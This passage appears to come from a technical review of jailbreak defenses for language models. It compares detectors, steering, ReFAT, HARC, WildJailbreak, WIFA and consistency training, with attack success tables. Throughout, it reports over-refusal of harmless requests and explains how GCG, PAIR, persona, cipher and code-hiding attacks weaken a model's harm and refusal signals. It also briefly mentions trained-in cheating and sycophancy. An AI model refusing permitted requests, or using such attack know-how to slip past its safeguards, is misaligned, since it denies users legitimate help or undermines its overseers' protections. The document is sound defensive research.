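The guard's low false-alarm rate may not hold on other data. Peng and colleagues measured it on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied harmless training prompts, and they acknowledge that this probably helped. They also used a version of WildChat filtered for inappropriate content, so the result is weak evidence about harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Other defenses have wrongly flagged such prompts. Akhi's classifier, for example, learned to flag harmless encoded text after just 24 new examples.

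A rapid response also requires noticing the new attack. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, attaches the jailbreak to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while their weekly retrained detector missed 0.2%. But the monitor was better at catching machine-generated attacks unlike anything in the training data. For the slower changes that made up most of their dataset, retraining the detector each week on its own verdicts worked as well as using human labels for every past prompt.

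### Does a wider range of attacks help?

A defender can also generate varied attacks before anyone uses them. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to attack another without showing it any known jailbreaks. The attacker earned a reward only when the target answered and the answer still fulfilled the original request. The researchers then trained the target, Llama-3.1-8B, to refuse the attacks that had succeeded. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way on attacks from PAIR.

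Both defenses were tested on five attack families, using a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing any harmful answer was. Training on the attacks discovered by the attacking model reduced the average score by 43.2%, and training on PAIR reduced it by 28.6%. The PAIR-trained model did well against PAIR and fell furthest behind the other model on the families least like PAIR. The other model's lead is more impressive than the averages suggest, because it wasn't trained on data from any of the five families.

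Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the open-ended search found reusable techniques that many attacks share. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the discovered attacks may also have been more varied than the PAIR attacks. A third training set, as varied as the discovered attacks but gathered from existing jailbreaks, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The model also learned to refuse harmless requests set in fiction. In one test, it answered all 100 everyday requests but only 44.4% of 250 safe prompts written to look dangerous, and only 8% of safe prompts set in games or stories. The researchers acknowledge that its responses depend more on a prompt's framing than on what the user wants. Some of its resistance to new attacks therefore came from refusing a whole style of request. Translation attacks, which do not depend on fiction, became slightly more effective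 on one of the two test sets.

The variety of attacks in the training data may sometimes matter very little. The defense in *AttentionSwitch* needed only 15 harmful examples and 15 harmless ones, and it did no worse when all the harmful examples came from a single kind of jailbreak, with average rejection rates of up to 98.3%. Six of the nine attacks in the test used machine-optimized strings, so many of the "unseen" families resembled one another. But that similarity can't explain why the defense did about as well when its harmful examples were plain requests with no jailbreaks.

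The method of training mattered far more. AttentionSwitch leaves the model's own weights unchanged. After fine-tuning of all its weights on 30 examples instead, Llama-3.1 rejected 98.7% of attacks but answered only 4.4% of harmless prompts. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53% to 24%, about the same as guessing. With AttentionSwitch and the same number of examples, it rejected 99.6% of attacks, answered 98% of harmless prompts and kept its MMLU score. Llama-3.1 already rejected 87.5% of the attacks before any of this training, so the few examples may mainly have strengthened its existing tendency to refuse.

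## Do different attacks work on a model in the same way?

If two attacks change a model's internal processing in the same way, a defense that reverses the change should stop both, even if its developers have seen only one of them. If each attack exploits a different weakness, developers have to find and fix each one separately. Researchers have studied models' internal processing to find out which is true, and two of the main studies reached opposite conclusions.

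### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*, which each layer updates in turn. We can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the prompt, such as whether the request is harmful. Fomin's detectors were probes. A *steering vector* is a direction in activation space that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs, to see how its behavior changes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, and steering can show whether the model's behavior depends on that information.

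Researchers usually find a direction by comparing averages. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations at the end of prompt *x*. The vector for a wrapper *w* is then

*v*<sub>*w*</sub> = average over many *I* of [*h*(*w*(*d*(*I*))) − *h*(*d*(*I*))]

An attack's vector is the average change in the model's activations when the attack's wrapper surrounds a request. If the vectors for role-play and for a string of nonsense characters point in the same direction, the two attacks change the activations in a similar way.

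Transfer between attack types is different from transfer between models. Activations are arranged differently in each model, so researchers compute new vectors and train new probes for every model. When they report that a finding holds across models, they usually mean that the same procedure worked in each. Similarly, if an attack text works on several models, we still don't know whether it produces activations similar to those of other attacks.

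### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, computed such vectors for 12 to 14 effective jailbreak types on each of four chat models. The vectors for different types were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. As a check, the researchers also built a vector from Italian translations of the requests. The translations did not work as jailbreaks, and their vector was much less similar to the others.

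They then took jailbreaks that had worked and ran them again while subtracting one type's vector from the activations. The success rate, averaged over all the types, fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 57% to 71%, so disturbing the model breaks some jailbreaks, but the jailbreak vectors stopped far more. For three of the models, the researchers built a vector for GCG, the method that searches for effective strings. It stopped every jailbreak in the test on all three, even though GCG's strings are meaningless to a human reader and most of the other jailbreaks were written in ordinary language.

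Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks have a common effect on how the model represents harm. They found a "harmfulness" direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly weakened activations in this direction by the end of the prompt. Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors made the vectors much less effective at blocking jailbreaks. On Vicuna 13B, the jailbreak success rate was 2.3% with the full vectors and 48.0% with that component removed.

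But loss of perceived harm can't be the whole explanation. On another model, MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness component made little difference (6.6% against 4.5%), so its jailbreaks must have something else in common. The size of the drop in perceived harm also didn't predict how often a jailbreak worked.

Steering might also have worked simply because subtracting a jailbreak vector makes a model more likely to refuse any request, which would stop many attacks regardless of how they work. Ball and colleagues checked for side effects only with MMLU, which doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests. Qwen1.5 14B, the model on which steering worked best, lost 16 percentage points on MMLU.

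*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) also found that different attacks work in a similar way, and used this to build a defense. The paper defines a "refusal feature" as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Four kinds of attack all pushed the activations of harmful requests in the direction opposite to this feature. When the researchers reset the activations along this feature to their average value for the same requests without the attack, the attacks mostly stopped working.

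Their defense, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. During some of this training, the researchers remove the refusal feature from the model's activations, so the model has to learn to refuse without its most obvious internal sign of harm. They recalculate the feature every four training steps because fine-tuning changes the activations. The training data also includes harmless conversations and 150 harmless requests that look risky. After training, the model runs normally. Removing the feature replaces an attack during training, so the developer doesn't have to search for attack texts.

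Yu and colleagues also trained each model on the same data without removing the feature, which separates the effect of the method from that of the examples. The table shows attack success rates:

| Model and attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
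| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-7B, GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-7B, PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% |

ReFAT did better against GCG than R2D2 did, even though R2D2 trains on GCG attacks. With R2D2, GCG still succeeded against Llama 22.5% of the time and against Mistral 22.7%. But on Gemma, ReFAT did no better than ordinary refusal training against human-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 9.9% of the time after either. Some GCG strings also continued to work by getting the model to use Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the feature from more varied language, so this defense also depends on the variety of its data.

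### Evidence for separate mechanisms

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes to predict whether each attempt would succeed from the activations at the end of the prompt. When the training data included every attack method, the best probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of five models and at least 70% of the time on the other two.

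Kirch and colleagues then withheld each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. On four models, mean accuracy fell to between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was often below random guessing. Accuracy was higher, at 74% to 79%, on Ministral 8B, which they describe as having no explicit safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. Hawkins and colleagues saw a much smaller drop on their most distinct type of jailbreak.

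The probes may have failed partly because they relied on a shortcut. The attacks differed greatly in how often they succeeded. On Ministral, the best attack worked more than 90% of the time and the median attack 26%. A probe could therefore do well on familiar attacks by identifying which attack was used, but this would be useless or misleading for a new attack. Fomin's detectors could similarly have identified the source of a prompt instead of the attack. If the probes used such a shortcut, their failure shows that they didn't learn a shared feature, but one might still exist. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed one.

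The probes detected something that affects the models' behavior. When Kirch and colleagues used their best nonlinear probes to steer the models toward refusal, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. But none of these requests were jailbreaks, so the test doesn't show whether the steering would stop an attack missing from the probes' training data.

Detecting an attack may also be easier than predicting whether it will succeed. *BASIS* (2026) describes probes that detect prompt injections from the activations of Qwen3-8B. Probes trained on any one of six attack types ranked prompts perfectly when tested on the others. This is a much easier test than the one Kirch and colleagues set, because all six types plant an instruction fairly directly and one of them combines others. Still, it shows that probes for an attack's presence can transfer well between attack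 types, even if probes for its success do not.

### One effect, several causes

The findings fit together if attacks prevent refusal in different ways. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured two directions separately. One represents whether the model recognizes the request as harmful, and the other whether it is about to refuse. They compared successful jailbreaks of three kinds on Llama-3.1-8B:

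- Persona prompts, which tell the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harm signal in place but weakened the refusal signal.
- Prompts from PAIR, which rewrites the request, weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal active.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, weakened both, so that its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

The persona prompts resemble competing objectives, because the model detects the harm but complies anyway. CodeAttack resembles mismatched generalization. The PAIR result is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. Evidently, these two directions don't capture everything that determines whether a model refuses.

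When the model began to answer the persona and PAIR prompts, its activations looked like those for any other harmful answer. The activations therefore reflected the harm while the model was writing, too late for it to change its response. These signals were weaker for CodeAttack.

Chua and colleagues designed their defense, also called HARC, to tie the two signals together. For each harmful training request, they measure how strongly the activations point in the harmfulness direction (*p*<sub>harm</sub>) and in the refusal direction (*p*<sub>ref</sub>), and fine-tune the model to reduce the penalty

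max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>harm</sub>) + max(0, *m* − *p*<sub>ref</sub>)

The penalty reaches zero only when both signals are at least as strong as the target *m*. They apply the same penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer, and an opposite one to harmless requests, for which both signals should stay low. The harmful training examples are plain requests without jailbreaks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

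| Test | Original model | Ordinary refusal training on the same data | HARC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASR, PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| ASR, persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| ASR, nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| ASR, CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

HARC stopped nearly all persuasion and nested-fiction attacks, which most people would call different techniques, but barely reduced CodeAttack's success rate. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen an existing signal, and CodeAttack leaves almost none. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, so the attack may leave a stronger signal in larger models.

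We can therefore expect a defense against one attack to cover another if the model still has some recognition of the harmful request under both. Grouping attacks this way doesn't match the usual division by technique. There is also a gap in the evidence for a shared mechanism, because most of it comes from attacks that leave the request readable. Ball and colleagues left out the Base64 and ROT13 jailbreaks but included one that splits the request into pieces. None of the four attacks Yu and colleagues tested is built around a cipher.

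### Defenses that train on no attacks

AttentionSwitch relies least on attack examples. It multiplies the output of selected attention heads by a factor between one fifth and five. The factor depends on what the head is processing, so the same head can have more influence on one prompt and less on another. Training determines which heads to adjust (20% of them by default) and how to set their factors. The adjustment applies only while the model processes the prompt.

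The developers train these factors on harmful requests paired with refusals in the model's own style, and on harmless requests paired with the model's own answers. Without any defense, the five models had an average rejection rate of 71.2%. Training with only plain harmful requests raised it to 96.44%, almost the same as the 96.58% reached with a mixture that included jailbreaks. Over-refusal rose from 8.6% to 10.3% with the plain requests and to 10.1% with the mixture.

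Leaving jailbreaks out of the training data sometimes even improved the defense. *AttentionSwitch* reports that DeepSeek-7B rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests alone, but 72.8% after training on the mixture, which included such jailbreaks. With only 15 harmful examples, the choice of examples may have had a large effect, so this is weak evidence that training on jailbreaks does harm, but better evidence that the defense didn't need them.

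These results suggest a third option besides teaching attacks and teaching techniques, which is to train only on the plain request, *d*(*I*). Intent-level training, by contrast, still uses wrapped prompts. Ordinary refusal training also uses plain requests, and jailbreaks regularly get past it. AttentionSwitch may do better because it can change so little about the model. It has only about 10,000 adjustable numbers, and they can only strengthen or weaken processing that the model already does. This leaves little room to memorize the training texts, but it also means that the model must already have some ability to recognize and refuse harmful requests.

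The tests don't show how broadly this option works, because none of the nine attack types hides the harmful request in a cipher or in code, the kind of attack HARC handled worst. PAIR was the hardest attack for the version trained on plain requests, which rejected 84.7% of PAIR prompts on DeepSeek-7B and 89.4% on OpenChat-3.5. When attackers ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, those models rejected 85.2% of prompts on average, compared with 59.2% for the undefended ones.

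Developers can also build a detector without jailbreak examples, but it can't just measure how strongly the model represents a request as harmful, because attacks weaken that representation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. Even the highest-scoring attack prompt was well below the blocking threshold.

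Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, try to solve this problem by following a prompt through all the layers. Their detector, MTK, works in three steps:

1. It stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer. None of them is a jailbreak.
2. For a new prompt, it ranks the stored prompts by distance at each layer and records how high the nearest harmless ones come.
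3. It compares this series of ranks with those of known harmless prompts, and flags the new prompt if its series is unusual.

A harmless prompt tends to stay close to other harmless prompts through all of the model's layers, while a jailbreak often starts nearer the harmful ones and moves toward the harmless ones in later layers. On Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 95% of GCG jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that mention dangerous subjects. MTK needs some harmless prompts of this second kind among its stored examples. Adding such prompts to the training data of seven other detectors usually reduced their false alarms, but most of the detectors then caught fewer attacks.

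Zhang and colleagues also tested the detectors against attacks designed with full knowledge of how each one worked. MTK still caught 76% of these attacks on Llama-2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B. Four other detectors that read a model's internal signals caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks designed for them on Llama, and none on Vicuna. Attackers can't optimize directly against MTK's ranks, so the researchers used an approximation, and a better one might let more attacks evade detection.

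Like ReFAT, *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) imitates attacks inside the model. ReFAT removes a single feature, while this method starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and searches for many directions that could lead it to comply. It then trains a steering system to push the resulting states back toward refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. If Kirch and colleagues are right that jailbreaks work in several ways, simulating many internal changes should protect better than simulating one. Across three models and six jailbreak families, attack success was mostly below 5%, although the method used no jailbreaks in training. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the activations that real jailbreaks produce, which may explain the improved protection.

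## Does training on named tactics teach the tactic or only its wording?

Some defenses need no jailbreak examples, but WildTeaming takes the opposite approach and tries to cover as many techniques as possible. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, describes how they collected techniques, which they call "tactics", from records of real chatbot use:

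1. They took two public collections of conversations and kept prompts from those that a moderation filter had flagged, provided that the prompts also got harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. About 16,850 prompts remained.
2. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand.
3. GPT-4 went through every prompt, extracted the plain request, marked the passages that used a known tactic, and described any new tactics it found.
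4. A clustering program merged tactics whose definitions meant nearly the same thing.

GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt, and clustering reduced them to 5,688 groups. Less familiar tactics include opening with a content warning and presenting the harm as a joke. The number of groups depends on how similar two definitions must be before the program merges them, so it doesn't mean there are thousands of independent ways to break a model.

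A language model writes each attack by combining a plain harmful request with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters then remove attacks that no longer make the original request or are no longer harmful. The researchers used this method to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble them, 82,728 harmful requests wrapped in tactics and 78,706 harmless requests wrapped in tactics.

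Only the model that writes the attacks receives the names of the tactics. The model being trained, like the guard classifier in Peng and colleagues' experiment, receives finished prompts and responses, with no labels for the tactics in each prompt. It could learn the tactics themselves, their usual wording, or the kind of request they accompany.

### What each part of the data contributes

The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 7B without safety training on 300,000 ordinary examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak (50,000 from each of its four parts). They repeated the training with some parts left out. The first three results columns in the table show attack success rates. "DAN" is a separate collection of human-written prompts, many of which tell the model to play a character without rules.

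| Safety data | Plain harmful requests | Wrapped harmful requests | DAN | Wrapped harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Wrapped, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Wrapped, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Plain and wrapped, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
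| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

A model that has learned to find the harmful request inside a wrapper should also refuse that request without the wrapper. The model trained only on wrapped harmful requests resisted 99% of wrapped attacks but complied with almost a third of plain harmful requests. It seems to have learned more about the wrappers than about the requests, although the plain requests came from a different benchmark, so their topics may explain part of the gap.

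Adding wrapped harmless requests almost eliminated the over-refusal. It also cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%, although none of the added examples contained a refusal. One explanation is that the wrapper alone no longer indicated whether to refuse, so the model had to learn to use the request itself, and this carried over to attacks from another source. But leaving out part of the dataset may also have reduced the total amount of safety data, which would favor the fuller mixtures.

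The main experiments withheld no tactics. The wrapped test prompts were new, but they came from the same method and the same pool of tactics. The 1.7% result therefore shows that the model resists new requests, wordings and combinations, but not how it would handle a tactic absent from training. DAN comes closest to testing an unseen tactic, but the chat logs probably contain many prompts like it. A stricter test could, for example, remove every group of tactics that involves fiction from training, add an equal number of other attacks, and then test the model on attacks that use fiction.

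### When the wrapper gives the answer away

Wu and colleagues base their method, Wrapper-Based Intent-Form Augmentation (WIFA), on the risk that a model will use the wrapper around a request as a cue for refusal. They put each of 250 harmful requests into seven kinds of wrapper, producing 1,750 prompts: academic research, fiction, safety consulting, a hypothetical case, a role without rules, an amoral persona and a restriction on the form of the answer. If the training data contain no other wrapped prompts, a model can get all of these right by refusing whenever a wrapper is present, regardless of the request.

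Wu and colleagues then put 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of wrapper, which adds 3,500 prompts. The share of wrapped prompts that are harmful is now

1,750 / (1,750 + 3,500) = 1/3

A model that refused every wrapped prompt would be wrong two times out of three.

The shortcut forms quickly, even in models that already have safety training. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models on about 1,200 WildJailbreak attacks each. They chose attacks that often but not always succeeded against the model being trained, and paired each attack with one of that model's own safe responses. A second version alternated the attacks with an equal number of wrapped harmless prompts.

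| Model and training | ASR | Wrapped harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Attacks and wrapped harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Attacks only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Attacks and wrapped harmless prompts | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

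Balancing the data undid only part of the damage here, but nearly all of it in WildJailbreak, which used roughly 40 times as many examples of each kind and added 300,000 ordinary ones. Balancing may therefore need a lot of data to work. The choice of attacks also mattered. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the harmless prompts with randomly chosen attacks instead of the hardest ones, the 8B model refused 30.0% of wrapped harmless prompts.

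Training on attacks also made both models refuse many harmless requests that had no wrapper (last column), so wrappers can't be the whole problem.

### Two ways to train on the request behind the wrapper

WIFA treats all versions of a request as one "intent group". For each wrapped prompt, the model learns to write out the plain request and then repeat its original response to that request. Wu and colleagues developed three versions of WIFA. The basic one, WIFA-SFT, fine-tunes a model on the 5,250 wrapped prompts and 500 unwrapped harmful ones.

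WIFA-Boost is designed for the strongest resistance to attacks. After WIFA-SFT, it trains the model again on the same harmful examples and the unwrapped versions of the 500 harmless requests.

The other version, A-GCRT (Anchored Group-Consistent Refusal Training), aims for less over-refusal. It uses a score *s*, which compares how strongly the model favors a refusing opening, such as "Sorry", with how strongly it favors an answering one, such as "Sure". A positive score means that the model leans toward refusal. Each training step takes three wrapped versions of one request, computes their scores and average score *s̄*, and adds two penalties to the usual training loss. The group-consistency penalty is the variance of the scores:

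*L*<sub>var</sub> = [(*s*₁ − *s̄*)² + (*s*₂ − *s̄*)² + (*s*₃ − *s̄*)²] / 3

The anchor penalty pushes the average in the right direction by a margin *m*, which is 5 in the main experiments:

*L*<sub>anchor</sub> = max(0, *m* − *s̄*) for a harmful request, or max(0, *m* + *s̄*) for a harmless one

Suppose the stop-sign question scores 6 in a story, 1 in an academic frame and −1 with an amoral persona. The average is 2, the consistency penalty is about 8.7 and the anchor penalty is 3. If all three scores were −4, the model would lean toward a harmful answer every time, but the consistency penalty would be zero. The anchor penalty would rise to 9 and push the model back toward refusal.

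The score depends only on the first token of the response, so A-GCRT's extra penalties act on how the model begins its answer. The model has to learn the rest of the answer from the ordinary training loss.

### Results on unfamiliar attacks

Wu and colleagues tested both versions on three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 15 attack families they kept out of training. They also ran two adaptive attacks, which searched for strings that worked against each trained model. The table gives average attack success rates.

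| Attack | Original models | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 held-out families | 47.2% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| GCG | 47.1% | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| RandomSearch | 49.6% | 12.7% | 21.3% |

Five of the 15 families are persona prompts that closely resemble two of the training wrappers. The average success rate over the other ten families also fell, from 39.5% to 9.5% with WIFA-Boost and 11.9% with A-GCRT, so the persona prompts don't account for the improvement. Even the success rate of past-tense questions, which look nothing like the seven wrappers, fell from 25.8% to 7.8% with WIFA-Boost and 13.7% with A-GCRT.

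Ciphers were an exception. WIFA-Boost raised the success rate of one cipher attack from 10.0% to 17.5% on Qwen and from 1.5% to 9.0% on Llama. Practice at writing out the hidden request may have made these models better at decoding messages without making them refuse the decoded requests, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

The comparison also lacks an important control, a model given only ordinary refusal training on the same harmful requests. On the 15 families, Wu and colleagues report results only for the original models and the two final versions of WIFA. In the HARC experiments, ordinary refusal training alone stopped most PAIR attacks, so the intent groups may account for less of the improvement than they seem to.

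The best evidence that WIFA does more than make models refuse is A-GCRT's result on Qwen. Attack success on the held-out families fell from 48.3% to 16.8%, while refusals on OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests on sensitive topics, fell from 25.7% to 17.4%. But refusals rose from 10.7% to 16.3% on XSTest, a second over-refusal test.

### Why balanced wrappers did not cure over-refusal

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on several partial versions of the WIFA data. They measured how often each model refused harmful requests in five altered forms: a simple cipher, logical appeals, false claims about who is asking, slang, and technical terms. The second column of results averages the refusal rates for the four forms other than the cipher.

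| Training | Altered harmful requests refused | Without the cipher | Over-refusal on OR-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 22.1% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 36.0% | 42.3% | 78.9% |
| WIFA's harmful examples only | 38.7% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With 2,000 plain harmless requests | 40.8% | 47.7% | 72.7% |
| With 3,500 wrapped harmless requests | 43.6% | 50.7% | 76.0% |
| With 500 plain harmless requests, written out before the answer | 47.5% | 45.2% | 52.9% |
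| WIFA-SFT | 63.6% | 55.5% | 69.7% |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.8% | 56.0% |
| A-GCRT | 46.7% | 34.0% | 17.4% |

The cipher results depend heavily on the judge. The language model that graded these tests classified 10.2% of the original Qwen's responses to enciphered requests as refusals, while GPT-4o classified 97.7% as refusals. The choice of judge matters for WIFA's main claim because adding written-out requests to the balanced wrappers raised the five-part average by 20 points, but by only about 5 points when the cipher is excluded.

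Training on balanced wrappers without written-out requests left over-refusal at 76.0%, higher than training on harmful examples alone did. This is probably partly because OR-Bench mostly contains plain questions, so a model that has stopped treating wrappers as a sign of harm improves little on it. The improvement should appear on wrapped harmless requests, as it did with WildJailbreak, but Wu and colleagues don't report testing this.

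The harmless examples may also have been too easy to tell from the harmful ones. They came from a general collection of instructions, and one is a question about how to reduce air pollution. A model can separate such requests from harmful ones by topic, without learning what makes a request on a dangerous topic harmless. WildJailbreak, by contrast, includes harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones.

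A model can still use other wording as a cue to refuse. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from harmful training requests and called the remaining text a "refusal trigger". Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused were closer to these triggers in its activations than harmless requests it answered. For example, the stop-sign question might leave a phrase about tools for cutting something down, and the model might then refuse a question about a dead tree. Putting harmful and harmless requests into the same wrappers wouldn't remove this cue.

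WIFA-SFT's data contain a new shortcut. All 500 unwrapped prompts are harmful, so the absence of a wrapper perfectly predicts refusal, and most OR-Bench prompts are unwrapped. WIFA-Boost adds unwrapped harmless requests and has a lower over-refusal rate, 56.0%. But 2,000 such requests did not help in one of the partial versions, so the shortcut can explain only some of the over-refusal.

The wording of the refusals may also contribute to false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divided safety responses into a statement of refusal and the reasons for it, and found that the statement was a significant cause of false refusals. Balancing the prompts leaves these formulaic statements in the training data.

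As the researchers increased the number of wrapped harmless examples from 562 to 4,500, over-refusal fell from 75.0% to 49.1%, rose to 69.7% and then fell to 58.2%. If the wrapper were the main cue, over-refusal should have fallen steadily. These swings also suggest that results vary a good deal from one training run to another.

A-GCRT was the only version that reduced Qwen's over-refusal below its original level. It needed both penalties, since over-refusal was 74.5% with group consistency alone and 48.7% with the anchor alone. A model can be consistent by refusing everything, so it makes sense that group consistency did not help by itself. The result also depended on the margin, which Wu and colleagues had fixed at 5 before trying other values. Over-refusal was 29.3% at a margin of 2.5 and 61.3% at 10. A-GCRT raised over-refusal on the other two models, from 30.9% to 38.9% on Llama and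 from 16.1% to 28.5% on Mistral. Without the cipher, Qwen also refused fewer altered harmful requests after A-GCRT than after training on WIFA's harmful examples alone, so some of the reduction in over-refusal came with a loss of safety.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that WIFA-Boost depends on the order of its two stages, because a model trained in the reverse order refused only 22.2% of the altered harmful requests. That model's results were almost identical to the original Qwen's on all five forms, even though its last stage produced a 63.6% refusal rate when used alone. A failed training run could explain this just as well as the order of the stages.

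### The same answer with and without the wrapper

Irpan and colleagues tested consistency training, which does not ask the model to write out the request. They wrapped each harmful request in several jailbreaks and kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, leaving between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. They then compared two methods. The first trains the model to answer the wrapped request as it had answered the plain one. The second trains it to produce similar activations for the text that the two prompts share at the end.

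On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on answers cut the attack success rate on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%, while training on activations cut it only to 52.2%. But training on answers also reduced the share of wrapped harmless requests that the model answered from 98.1% to 73.1%, while training on activations reduced it to 95.2%. The reported results combine jailbreaks from training with new ones, so they don't show how much of the protection extended to new wrappers.

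In principle, consistency training should not cause over-refusal. If the model gives the same response to *w*(*d*(*I*)) as to *d*(*I*), it will still answer a harmless request inside a wrapper. But every training pair contained a harmful request, so the model could do equally well in training by refusing all wrapped prompts, the same shortcut that Wu and colleagues describe. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding harmless examples would fix the problem but left them out to compare the methods alone.

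Han and colleagues kept the goal of consistency but changed how the model learns it. Instead of imitating a fixed answer, the model writes its own response to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request and rates how likely it would have been to write each token *y* of that response. Training reduces the difference

log *p*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | wrapped prompt) − log *p*<sub>frozen</sub>(*y* | plain request)

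where both probabilities also take account of the tokens written so far. The model therefore gets corrections on the mistakes it currently makes, and it has no fixed text to memorize.

The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests with jailbreaks from PAIR and tested them on 100 other requests. With prepared jailbreaks, the new method and ordinary consistency training both left attack success at 4% or lower. The researchers also trained an attacking model against each defended one. In the paper's results, its success rate was near zero against the new method and averaged 5% against ordinary consistency training. But the abstract implies 13% for the ordinary method and the introduction gives 87%, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Although the test requests were new, training and the prepared test used the same attack method, and neither test withheld an attack family.

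The new method also did less damage to other abilities. On one model, gpt-oss-20b, ordinary consistency training reduced accuracy to single digits on all three general tests, while the new method preserved much more of it.

If consistency training taught models to ignore pressure in general, training against one kind of pressure would help against others. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma-3-27B. Training on jailbreaks reduced the influence of a user's mistaken suggestions by 58% but barely changed the model's jailbreak rate (49% before, 51% after). Training the model to stay calm after repeated rejection raised its jailbreak rate to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. It apparently learned a specific behavior that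 helps only in some situations.

Consistency training can also reinforce a model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers deliberately gave models several bad behaviors and then applied consistency training. The training suppressed some, including cheating on tasks, but strengthened others, especially agreeing with users. The result depended on whether a behavior stayed stable when the prompt changed. The researchers therefore recommend fixing stable faults first and testing for new weaknesses afterward.

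### Ignoring a technique or understanding it

Neither WIFA nor consistency training rewards a model for distinguishing a role-play frame from an academic one. A model that couldn't tell frames apart could still score perfectly if it identified the underlying request. These methods mostly teach a model to ignore such techniques, which causes problems when the frame is part of what the user wants.

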